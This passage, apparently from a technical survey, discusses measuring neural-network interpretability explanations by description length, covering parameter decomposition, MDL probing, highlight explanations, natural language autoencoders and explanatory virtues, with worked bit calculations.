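The disagreement between runs is also a problem for the bit count. If many decompositions are about equally short and accurate, description length can't be used to choose between them. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct set of mechanisms. Transcoders with their usual training reached an average similarity between runs of 0.81 per layer, but those trained on the final output did no better than VPD.

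### Deletions chosen to do harm

The results were weakest under a harder search for damaging deletions. That search was limited to one set of values of r for each batch of 128 passages, and could change only subcomponents that VPD had marked as wholly or partly unimportant. We did the conversion to bits in the last column.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original outputs (nats per token) | Residual cost (bits per token) |
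|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 5.5 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 36.4 |
| 320 | 40.2 | 58.0 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would leave a residual of at most 15.6 bits. After 160 steps, the supposedly unimportant deletions have therefore made the predictions far worse than uniform guessing, with the altered model confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

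Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, though they don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. A network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise to the output. Normally the noise mostly cancels, but a search could delete all the circuits that push the output one way and keep those that push it the other way. The same difficulty loosened the proofs about the four-number network. Here the search must use one set of values for the whole batch, which is supposed to prevent it from exploiting such accidents and makes the figure of 40.2 harder to dismiss. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the deletions that people will actually make, but they have no rule for how much that is.

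A stricter test can produce a very different explanation. The model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547 after an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v". When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted whatever they could without losing this prediction, 14 subcomponents remained. Those 14 failed entirely under adversarial deletion. A search that used adversarial deletion kept 162 subcomponents for the same prediction two tokens earlier, right after the "u".

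The additional parts probably matter. Deleting the relevant outputs of the attention in layer 1 from the original model cuts the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. The probability falls similarly, to 0.021, under the adversarial test, but stays close to 1 under simple deletion, as if that layer didn't matter. The list of 14 would still score better on a bit count based on simple deletion.

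Deletion also requires some text on which the model doesn't need a given circuit. In the discussion of a post announcing the work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the developers acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

### Explaining only part of the behaviour

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduced the work by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. The subcomponents must reproduce the output on those inputs without Δ. On all other text, Δ stays fully switched on, so it can hold everything unrelated to the chosen inputs. Neither its size nor its use counts against the explanation.

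They applied this to the same four-layer model, using code in CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Using roughly 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of them active on an average token. A model built from these subcomponents alone had a divergence of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

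Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested whether the subcomponents do what they seem to do. A 12-layer model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the standard abbreviations in Python code. They picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the directions they write to. The model then gave each library the other's abbreviation, with little change on most other text. Since training had not optimised for swaps, this is better evidence of a real mechanism than another deletion test would be. The example is easy, however, because it involves short memorised phrases. They also warn that if a network does the same thing in several ways, the method may find only some of them and leave the rest in Δ.

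### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may involve several subcomponents in different matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues group those that the model uses together. They choose the grouping that minimises

the sum over groups of s × (log2(k) + α × r),

where k is the number of groups, s is the number of tokens that use a given group, and r is now the group's rank, which is the number of rank-one subcomponents in it. A token uses a group if any member has a causal importance above 0.01.

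The two terms describe messages to different receivers. One receiver gets the whole dictionary of groups and then, for each token, the names of the groups in use, at log2(k) bits each. Each of the others gets an explanation of a single token and has no dictionary, so the sender must write out the matrices, which takes a number of bits proportional to r. The bits for the first receiver's dictionary are omitted because, according to a footnote, they become negligible over a large dataset.

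The number α sets how many bits each rank-one matrix counts for. If α is zero, it is best to put everything in one group, since naming the only group takes log2(1) = 0 bits. If α is very large, merging subcomponents saves bits only if they are always active together, because on any token where only some of them are active, the receiver has to read a matrix that the model isn't using.

For example, take two subcomponents that are each used on 1,000 tokens, with k = 10,000 and α = 10. Separately they need 2 × 1,000 × (13.3 + 10), or about 46,600 bits. If 90 per cent of their uses coincide, the merged group is active on 1,100 tokens and needs 1,100 × (13.3 + 20), or about 36,600 bits. If only 30 per cent coincide, it is active on 1,700 tokens and needs about 56,600, so they should stay apart. In general, when both are used equally often and there are many groups, merging helps if

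α < (q / (1 − q)) × log2(k) / 2,

where q is the share of one subcomponent's uses that coincide with the other's. (The paper's formula for the cost of a merge reuses a symbol that earlier counted the tokens on which two groups are both active. The condition follows only if the symbol now counts the tokens on which at least one of them is.)

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. To avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping, it usually picks at random from the few merges that would give the lowest totals. It continues until only one group is left, then returns the groups from the point where merging stopped reducing the total.

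The resulting groups depend on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. If α were the number of bits needed to write out a subcomponent, it would be very large. At 7 bits per number, an attention subcomponent takes 10,752 bits. We calculate that with α set to that value, two subcomponents would merge only if about 99.94 per cent of their uses coincided. A smaller α may give more useful groups, but it would then represent how much we expect a person to read rather than the length of a message.

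The method also compares uses only at the same position in the text. Attention often matches a query at one token with a key at an earlier one, so the grouping can miss a mechanism whose two halves are never active at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues relied on the groups only occasionally because they found most single subcomponents understandable on their own.

### Short weights and long computations

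Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation that turns an input into an output, but VPD minimises the description length of the weights involved in it, which they call "merely a proxy measure". They have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and no reason to think that low rank and the frequency penalty are the best substitutes.

The difference comes mostly from how the parts interact. Two rank-one matrices may each be easy to describe, but if both feed the same neuron, its response to the two together may not equal the sum of its responses to each. The 205 subcomponents active on an average token form 20,910 pairs. Most pairs may not interact in any way that matters, and early tests by Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could be. But the length of the weights is the same whether or not the pairs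 interact.

Much of what attention computes depends on how query and key subcomponents interact. Layer 1 uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs. How strongly a pair interacts can vary across the six attention heads and with the distance between the two tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair, active on nearly every token, that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, an effect that separate descriptions of the two subcomponents would not reveal.

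The attribution graphs show how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a particular text, but not the function that connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without also having the model, so the message is still incomplete by the standards of a two-part code.

### Pricing a whole interpretation

Gauderis and colleagues offer a more complete list of what to count. They bound the complexity of an explanation by three lengths:

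wiring + components + interpretation.

The wiring is the diagram of which parts feed into which, and the components are the functions those parts compute. Gauderis and colleagues call their combined cost the objective representation cost. The interpretation cost is subjective because it measures how hard it is to connect the components with concepts a particular person already has. They prove that the sum of these costs is never smaller than the length of the shortest statement of the explanation, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on the explanation's length but not necessarily the length itself.

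Splitting a component makes the pieces simpler but adds connections between them, and the pieces may be harder to understand. Under the proposed criterion, a new decomposition is better if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

The May 2026 paper contains one example, worked by hand, and no experiments on trained networks. The example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each component or wire takes 16. As a single table, the classifier needs 2,096 bits. A version with three components, in which the colour scores also depend on part of the animal calculation, needs 1,824 bits. Removing that unnecessary connection saves eight weights and one wire, which brings the total down to 1,744 bits.

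The order depends on how many bits are counted for each component or wire. By our calculation, if each counts for 75 bits or more, the single table would be the shortest of the three. A much shorter version, which the paper doesn't discuss, uses one table for animals and one for colours. It leaves out the intermediate step, with four numbers, that the animal scores pass through, because two linear steps in a row can always be replaced by one. With the same bit counts, this version takes 1,136 bits.

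This version computes the same scores without the intermediate step. If the original classifier did calculate those four numbers, the shortest description leaves out part of how it worked. The same problem arose with ARC's circuit, where "x OR (NOT x)" matched every output without explaining the gates. VPD is more restrictive because its parts must add up to the original matrices.

Gauderis and colleagues' formula includes what VPD's count of weights leaves out, the wiring and the functions that the parts compute together, but it doesn't yet give a number for them. Users must choose the code for components themselves, and nobody has a tested code for the interactions between VPD's subcomponents. The paper guarantees that a shorter representation is always a better explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to whatever is easier to interpret. But this assumes that someone already knows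 how to rank components by how easy they are to interpret, which is much of what the missing measure would have to provide.

An interpretation is complete if every component has an explanation that people can understand, and explanations based on the model's structure must agree with those based on what its parts do. Decision trees meet this standard because people can read their structure directly. Gauderis and colleagues also require that a reader can reconstruct each component's function from its explanation, within a chosen tolerance. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true but fails this test, as would an explanation that predicts the model's outputs but gets its internal steps wrong.

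VPD's present labels fall far short of this. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of 10,000 subcomponents. One in layer 1 has the label "fires on punctuation and symbols". The label takes about 76 bits at the rate we used for "fires after a digit", while the subcomponent's 1,536 numbers take 10,752 bits at 7 bits each. The label roughly describes what activates the subcomponent but not the direction it writes to, so a reader could not rebuild even half of the subcomponent from it.

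## Highlighted words and probes: code length as a test of an explanation

A label may be too rough to rebuild a subcomponent from, but still help a reader predict what the network does. To measure that help in bits, researchers can give an explanation to a learner, have it predict what the network did, and count the bits needed to correct its predictions. The technique comes from work on probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from another network's activations.

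### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A typical probe takes a network's activations for one word and predicts the word's part of speech. Only the probe is trained, and the network stays fixed. If the probe is accurate, researchers tend to conclude that the activations encode parts of speech.

A large probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang showed this in 2019 with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. The activations have no structure that matches these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran the test on ELMo, an early language model, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe got 93.7 per cent of the real labels right and 96.3 per cent of the random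 ones.

Random labels are easier to learn from the lowest layer because it gives a word the same activations in every sentence. A probe can use these activations to look up a word's random label, but not to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. Earlier researchers had shrunk the probe or its training set until random labels became hard to learn, but they had to choose the sizes by hand.

### Two codes that include the probe

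Voita and Titov instead ask how many bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. With n words and K possible labels, a code that ignores the activations takes n × log2(K) bits. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe.

Their variational code is a two-part code that states each of the probe's weights only as precisely as the predictions require. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the rest. The length is

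KL(β‖α) + the average over β of Σ log2(1/p(yᵢ|xᵢ)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, xᵢ the activations for word i, yᵢ its label and p the probe's probability for that label. For example, if α spreads a weight evenly between 0 and 1 and β narrows it to an interval of length 1/8, the weight adds log2(8) = 3 bits. A weight that can take any value in the range adds none.

The online code never sends the weights. Both sides start with the same untrained probe and the same training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels at log2(K) bits each, and both sides train on it. They use the resulting probe to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the length is

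t₁ × log2(K) + Σ log2(1/p(yⱼ|xⱼ)),

where the sum covers all labels after the first block, and p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before label j. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1 per cent of the data. Each later block roughly doubles the amount sent, so the last one covers half of the data.

In our invented example, 16 yes-or-no labels arrive in four blocks. One set of labels follows a simple rule, and the other is arbitrary. The table gives the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label.

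| Labels in block | Probability, simple rule | Bits | Probability, arbitrary labels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 4.12 |
| Total: 16 | | 4.56 | | 11.57 |

Suppose that after training on all 16 labels, both probes give every correct label a probability of 0.97. They then have the same final accuracy, and either could encode all the labels in 0.70 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the difference between the online code length and these 0.70 bits as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The difference is 3.9 bits for the simple rule and 10.9 bits for the arbitrary labels.

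### Real labels against random ones

On the part-of-speech data, which has about 950,000 training words and 45 labels, encoding the labels without a probe takes a little over five million bits. The results below are in thousands of bits, with those for the real labels given before those for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
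| Middle | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Top | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At the lowest layer, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, but their code is about 1.7 times as long as the code for the real labels. At the other two layers, it is more than five times as long. Variational training also removes units the probe doesn't need. At the lowest layer, it kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

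Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at the lowest layer gave the wrong order eight times, while code length never did. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of the middle and top layers, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

A short code still doesn't prove that the network learned the property. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones and ran a slightly different part-of-speech test. The online code took 462,000 bits from the lowest layer alone, 294,000 from the first random layer and 192,000 from the trained one. So even random processing of the surrounding words makes the labels much easier to read. A short code also doesn't show that the network uses the property.

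### Marked words as help for a learner

*Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) applied the online code to explanations written by people. The learner had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair in the dataset, annotators had marked the relevant words and written a short explanation of the correct label. With 10,000 pairs, both the marked words and the written explanations shortened the code for the labels, and the marked words shortened it more.

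The researchers treated the highlighted words as shared information, which adds no bits. That suits their question of whether being able to find relevant words would help with the task, but a net saving would have to count the bits needed to specify those words. One of their examples pairs "A man and a woman are dancing in the crowd" with "A man and woman dance alone". Marking two of these 16 words, say "crowd" and "alone", takes log2(120) = 6.9 bits, while the label takes only log2(3) = 1.6. The annotators were also explaining the correct label, so their choice of words may partly reveal it.

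### Highlights for a language model's answers

A highlight explanation gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to a model's answer. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores reveal if an answer came from a supplied passage or from the model's memory. They gave models a question with a passage that contradicts the answer the model gives without it. For example, if a model places the football club Newport County in Newport, the passage might put its headquarters in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory. Other versions of the test use an irrelevant passage, two conflicting passages, or one conflicting and one irrelevant passage.

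They compared four methods:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures how far the answer's logit falls.
- Integrated gradients adds up each token's effect on the logit as the input changes gradually from blank to the real text.
- The attention method uses the attention weights of the most influential head in the last layer.
- MechLight, their own method, searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over its rival, and uses that head's attention weights.

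The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights (GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models) and four datasets (Fakepedia, World Capital, CounterFact and ConflictQA).

One of the tests measures simulatability, or how well someone with the explanation can predict what the model did. The learner is a small network that receives the five highest scores from the passage, or from each passage if there are two. It predicts which source the model used, and the online code adds up its surprisals:

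bits per example = (1/N) × Σ log2(1/p(yₜ|xₜ)),

where xₜ holds the scores for example t, yₜ is the source, and p comes from the learner trained on earlier examples. The learner first trains on 10 per cent of the data, then updates after every ten examples. Sun and colleagues average the result over ten random orders. If the labels used in the initial training add no bits, the total is too low by up to 0.1 bits per example.

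Sun and colleagues plot the code lengths and report that these follow the same trends as a second measure, the share of uncertainty about the source that the scores remove. Their percentages are for this second measure. The last column is for a separate test, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the answer word, so a method that always ranks that word first gets 1.

| Method | Uncertainty removed, one conflicting passage | Uncertainty removed, two passages | Rank score, one conflicting passage |
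|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | below 17.9% | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | below 17.9% | 0.147 |

MechLight did best overall, although feature ablation was slightly ahead with a single conflicting passage. Feature ablation's results varied a lot between models and datasets. With two long passages, each of the four methods favoured one position. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one.

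Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the evaluation with the same percentages. Sun adds in the introduction that the single head MechLight uses may account for only part of what drives the answer.

### How far to trust the ranking

The percentages come from an estimator that treats the share of each label among an example's five nearest neighbours as a probability. With only five neighbours, the labels often split unevenly by chance, so this method finds patterns in noise. We calculate that if the two sources were equally common, completely random scores would appear to remove about 17 per cent of the uncertainty, slightly more than MechLight's 16.5. The two weakest methods score lower still, at 9 per cent, which we can't explain from the published description. The code lengths are more trustworthy, because a learner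 given random scores would need at least one bit per example on average. Sun and colleagues added the code length for a similar reason, since their other measure doesn't penalise complexity and can overfit.

The learner also receives only five numbers, without the tokens they belong to, so highlighting "Ankara" and highlighting "the" with the same scores would count as the same explanation. Integrated gradients ranks the answer word almost as well as MechLight does, and integrated gradients' highlights might be more useful to a learner that also received the tokens.

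MechLight may also have an unfair advantage. It chooses its head according to which source the model used, which is the label the learner has to predict. If the heads it picks for memory answers typically have flatter attention than those it picks for passage answers, the learner can recognise the type of head without learning anything about the particular example. In the extreme case, a "method" that scored every token 1 for passage answers and 0 for memory answers would bring the code length close to zero. This is equivalent to choosing a code after seeing the data, and it works because the scores add no bits to the total.

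### What it would take to charge for a highlight

The online code measures how hard it is for the learner to predict the source from the scores, but it leaves out the highlight itself. Sun and colleagues fix the highlight at five tokens because people tend to attend to only a few causes, and they report similar findings with three and nine.

Fixing the length of the highlight keeps the comparison between methods fair. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) found that its measure of how much each highlighted word matters fell as the highlight grew from 1 to 20 per cent of the text, and it recommends comparing methods only at equal length. But comparisons at a fixed length can't show whether a five-word highlight is better than a three-word one.

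*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), an earlier study from the same group, does measure a highlight's complexity. It divides each score by the total and takes the entropy of the resulting shares, which is low when a few tokens have most of the weight. The study reports this entropy separately from simulatability. Subtracting it from simulatability would not give a net saving, because it isn't the number of bits needed to send the highlight. A highlight with all its weight on one token has an entropy of zero, but telling a receiver which of 150 tokens it is takes 7.2 bits.

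Counting the bits spent on a highlight requires a code for it. Choosing five tokens out of 150 takes about 29 bits, and sending five scores at 7 bits each takes another 35. Knowing the source of the answer saves at most one bit, so every method in the comparison would spend far more bits than it saved, however well it predicted the source. Assuming that the receiver already has the highlighting method doesn't help, because all four methods need access to the language model, and a receiver with the model can run it and see the answer.

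A highlight could save as many bits as it uses only by predicting more of the model's behaviour. In an idealised case, the model changes its answer whenever someone deletes at least one of five particular tokens. A 150-token passage has 11,175 pairs of tokens, and 735 of them include at least one of the five. Stating the outcome of deleting each pair takes about 3,900 bits if the receiver knows only how often the answer changes. Highlighting the five tokens takes 29 bits and predicts every outcome. The highlight would save nothing on single-token deletions, because it would only list the five that change the answer, like the list of a neuron's firings.

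Real highlights would contain mistakes, and correcting them would take extra bits. Sun and colleagues already mask highlighted tokens and measure the effect on the answer, but they use this as a separate test of faithfulness. Integrated gradients and attention do well on that test even though they reveal little about the source.

Counting the bits needed to specify the highlight would also settle how many words to highlight. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) lets the number vary between examples, up to a fixed limit, and finds that most examples in its datasets of longer texts need fewer words than the limit allows. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) trains models that select words under a penalty for missing a target share of the text, but the researcher has to choose both the target and the strength of the penalty. With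 a code for the highlight, the number of bits each extra word adds follows from the length of the passage. Going from five highlighted tokens to six out of 150 adds log2(145/6) = 4.6 bits, so the sixth is worth including only if it reduces the residual code length by more than that.

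## Limits of shortness as a measure: language, readability and other virtues

A highlighted word has an obvious code because everyone can agree on the number of tokens in a passage, but the length of an English label, a diagram or a mechanism depends on the language someone chooses to encode it.

### Does the choice of language matter?

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of an object's shortest program, seems to avoid the choice. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

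|K_A(D) − K_B(D)| ≤ c

for all data D, where K_A and K_B are the lengths of the shortest programs in each language. The proof rests on the fact that someone can write an interpreter for B in A. Any program in B then becomes a program in A with the interpreter placed in front, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length.

The constant doesn't grow with the data, but it can be large. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, the constant far exceeds the 40 bits that the label "fires after a digit" took and the 469 that the neuron's whole behaviour took. The neuron's labels could then rank in opposite orders in two languages without contradicting the theorem. Grünwald likewise notes that with small samples, the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

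More data reduces the problem. On 100,000 tokens with the same firing rates, the baseline is about 46,900 bits and the label's residual about 10,800, so it hardly matters whether the label takes 40 bits or 400. But the penalty on length then hardly matters either. The 25-bit exception that removed 3 of 15 errors saved only 9 bits on 1,000 tokens, whereas on 100,000 tokens it saves about 900.

Grünwald's reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that MDL doesn't allow just any code. Its refined version uses one code for a whole family of hypotheses. It adds the family's parametric complexity, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses in the family, to the code length under the best-fitting member. The added term can capture flexibility that a count of parameters misses. For example, Stevens' law, y = ax^b, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), both from psychophysics, have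 two parameters each. But when researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted better in 67 per cent of trials.

Refined MDL removes the effect of wording on a label's score, but it also removes the preference for short labels. We calculate that for a fixed list of K labels, the added term is at most log2 K bits, or about 20 bits for a million labels. This term is the same for every label on the list, and someone still has to draw up the list. When there are infinitely many candidates, such as all English sentences, the general form of refined MDL again relies partly on two-part codes.

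Even in an agreed general-purpose language, no program can find the shortest description of every possible string of data. Suppose one existed and was 50,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to check strings in order until it found one whose shortest description exceeds a million bits, and then print that string. This longer program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

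Any explanation's length is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the best one. For example, ARC explained its circuit in 23 bits, but an explanation of about 12 bits turned out to exist. Grünwald recommends restricting the language until the shortest description becomes computable, and accepting that some regularities will go unnoticed. A code that uses only the frequencies of digits would treat the digits of π as random, although a short program prints them. A positive net saving is still good evidence of structure if the code was fixed in advance, but failing to find a saving is weak evidence that there is no structure.

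### Pricing an English sentence

Ayonrinde and colleagues say that an explanation is typically a statement in natural language, but in practice they count the bits in an SAE's codes. They acknowledge in a footnote that turning features into words would be a further step. One could measure the statement's length in bits by adding up the surprisals of its tokens under a language model. At GPT-2's average of 4.8 bits per token on web text, a five-token label takes about 24 bits.

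Measuring an explanation's length by the probability of its words makes familiar phrases short and rare words long. A word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and a word with a probability of one in a million takes about 20, even if the network detects both concepts equally simply. That is reasonable if the concepts in a network are about as common as the words for them. Otherwise, the measure favours a vague everyday label over an exact technical one.

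The number of bits needed to encode an explanation also depends on the language model's prompt. Telling the model that a neuron label follows means that "fires on" takes almost no bits. Showing it the texts on which the neuron fires could do the same for the correct label, but a receiver without those texts could not decode the message.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) contains something close to a test of this kind of pricing. Its method, MILAN, describes a neuron in an image network from the 15 images that activate it most strongly. Human annotators wrote 60,000 descriptions of such image sets, and the researchers trained two models on them. One estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would use description d for images E. The other estimates p(d), the probability of the description for any neuron. MILAN picks the description with the highest

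log p(d|E) − λ × log p(d).

The second term seems to reward improbable wording, the opposite of what MDL does. But Bayes' rule turns the formula into

log p(E|d) + (1 − λ) × log p(d),

apart from a term that is the same for every description. The first part is the residual cost with its sign reversed, and −log p(d) is the explanation cost. By our reading, λ = 0 therefore charges the full price of the description, as a two-part code does, and λ = 1 charges nothing. MILAN uses λ = 0.2, which charges four-fifths. The paper also reports results for λ = 0. The scores below measure how closely the descriptions resemble those that people wrote.

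| Network and training images | Full price | Four-fifths of the price |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Counting only some of a description's bits helped on all four networks. Counting none tended to produce disfluent text, because the formula then discourages common words such as "the". These results suggest that counting all the bits makes labels more generic, but they are weak evidence about bit accounting. The two probability models were trained separately, so Bayes' rule holds only approximately between them, and a description can resemble human wording without helping anyone predict the neuron. We know of no one who has calculated the net number of bits such labels save, using a language model to measure the description's length and new inputs to measure the residual.

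A simpler approach counts every concept equally. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, and adds another concept only if it raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02. Explanations were particularly short for neurons in vision transformers, a type of image network. The paper suggests that these neurons tend to be either easy to interpret or very hard, and that both kinds end up with few concepts. A short explanation may therefore mean that the search found almost nothing that predicts the neuron's activations.

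### Text that identifies an activation without explaining it

A code written in English is not necessarily readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This description replaces an SAE's list of active features. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

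The reconstruction objective does not require the text to make sense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and they penalise the describing model for moving away from its initial style. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can be read as extra code length for unusual wording. But it does not measure the code length of the whole description, because a long description in the usual style adds nothing to it.

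Fluent descriptions can be wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the describing model may claim that the text mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false sentence can do this as well as a true one if the rebuilding model has learned which activations go with it.

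Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the content matters too. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but not that the words correctly describe what kind of state the model is in. We agree, and counting bits wouldn't show whether the description is correct either.

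A better measure of the residual may help limit false claims. If one description implies that a number is either +1 or −1, and another implies a bell curve around 0 with the same variance, the best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same expected squared error. But the first description leaves only one bit to send, while the second leaves more if the receiver needs the number precisely. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the describing model on a bound on the activation's likelihood, which is closely related to residual code length. On models from three families, this method kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary training while limiting the growth of false claims and writing defects.

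### Bits, computing time and human effort

A compressed file contains everything in the original document in fewer bits, but nobody can read it. Ordinary English is easier to read partly because it is redundant. A reader can guess a missing letter or notice a mistake, whereas one wrong bit in a compressed file may spoil much of what follows.

Computing time is separate from description length. A computer can unpack the file almost at once, but some short descriptions take much longer to use. "The trillionth decimal digit of π" is a short phrase, but finding the digit takes a long calculation. An uncompressed table of the first trillion digits gives the answer immediately but takes up about 3.3 trillion bits. Compact proofs measure computing time but not human effort, which can be large even without a computer, as with a long argument in plain words.

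One reply is that people never have to read the compressed form. The bits measure how much structure an explanation captures, and software can expand the compressed form into readable prose. This works for a manual, which makes sense once expanded, but not if the shortest code consists of mixed features, because expanding them returns the same mixtures.

An unpacked explanation can also be too long to read in full. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suggest local decodability as a further quality, borrowing the idea from the theory of error-correcting codes. An explanation is locally decodable if a reader can retrieve one part without reading the whole. They measure this by the number of queries needed to recover one bit, and note that shorter codes tend to need more queries. One example is the rule that an SAE's features must make sense separately, which added about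 two bits per sample in our invented case with 64 features. Researchers can calculate how many bits such a requirement adds, but they can't judge from bits alone whether it is worth having.

### Other qualities of a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a case in which two papers proposed contradictory mechanisms for how a network performs the same algorithmic task. To choose between explanations, they collect "explanatory virtues" from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. They think these properties make an explanation more likely to be true. The last column of the table is our own comparison with a two-part code.

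| Account | Virtues | What a two-part code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Fit to the data, narrow predictions, prior plausibility, linking separate observations | Fit and links through the residual cost; the prior through the explanation cost |
| Kuhnian | Fit, consistency, scope, simplicity, success on new data | Fit and simplicity; new data only if someone tests on them |
| Deutschian | Falsifiability, being hard to vary | Being hard to vary, in part |
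| Nomological | Use of general laws | Nothing directly |

This framework has three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, such as active features. Conciseness is the explanation's description length in bits, given some background theory, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. In the framework, parsimony is the weakest of the three because an elaborate entity and a trivial one count equally.

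An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

When both terms are measured in bits, this score is the negative of the two-part code length. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit shortens that length.

Their example of the seasons shows what the formula misses. A Greek myth attributes winter to Demeter's sadness while her daughter visits Hades, but other gods would do equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it correctly predicts opposite seasons in the two hemispheres. A calendar stating which months are cold in each hemisphere explains nothing, yet it is shorter than the theory of the tilt and fits a record of cold months just as well. The best reply to this problem is to widen the data to include day lengths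 and the height of the Sun at many latitudes. The calendar then needs a new entry for each, while the tilt accounts for them all.

Before any of the virtues are considered, the framework requires an explanation of a network's mechanism to refer to real parts of the model and give a testable, step-by-step causal account. A short summary of the outputs doesn't meet this requirement, however many bits it saves. A full trace of the network's calculations does, and it is perfectly accurate, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it as a good explanation mainly because it isn't simple. They therefore still need something like a count of bits.

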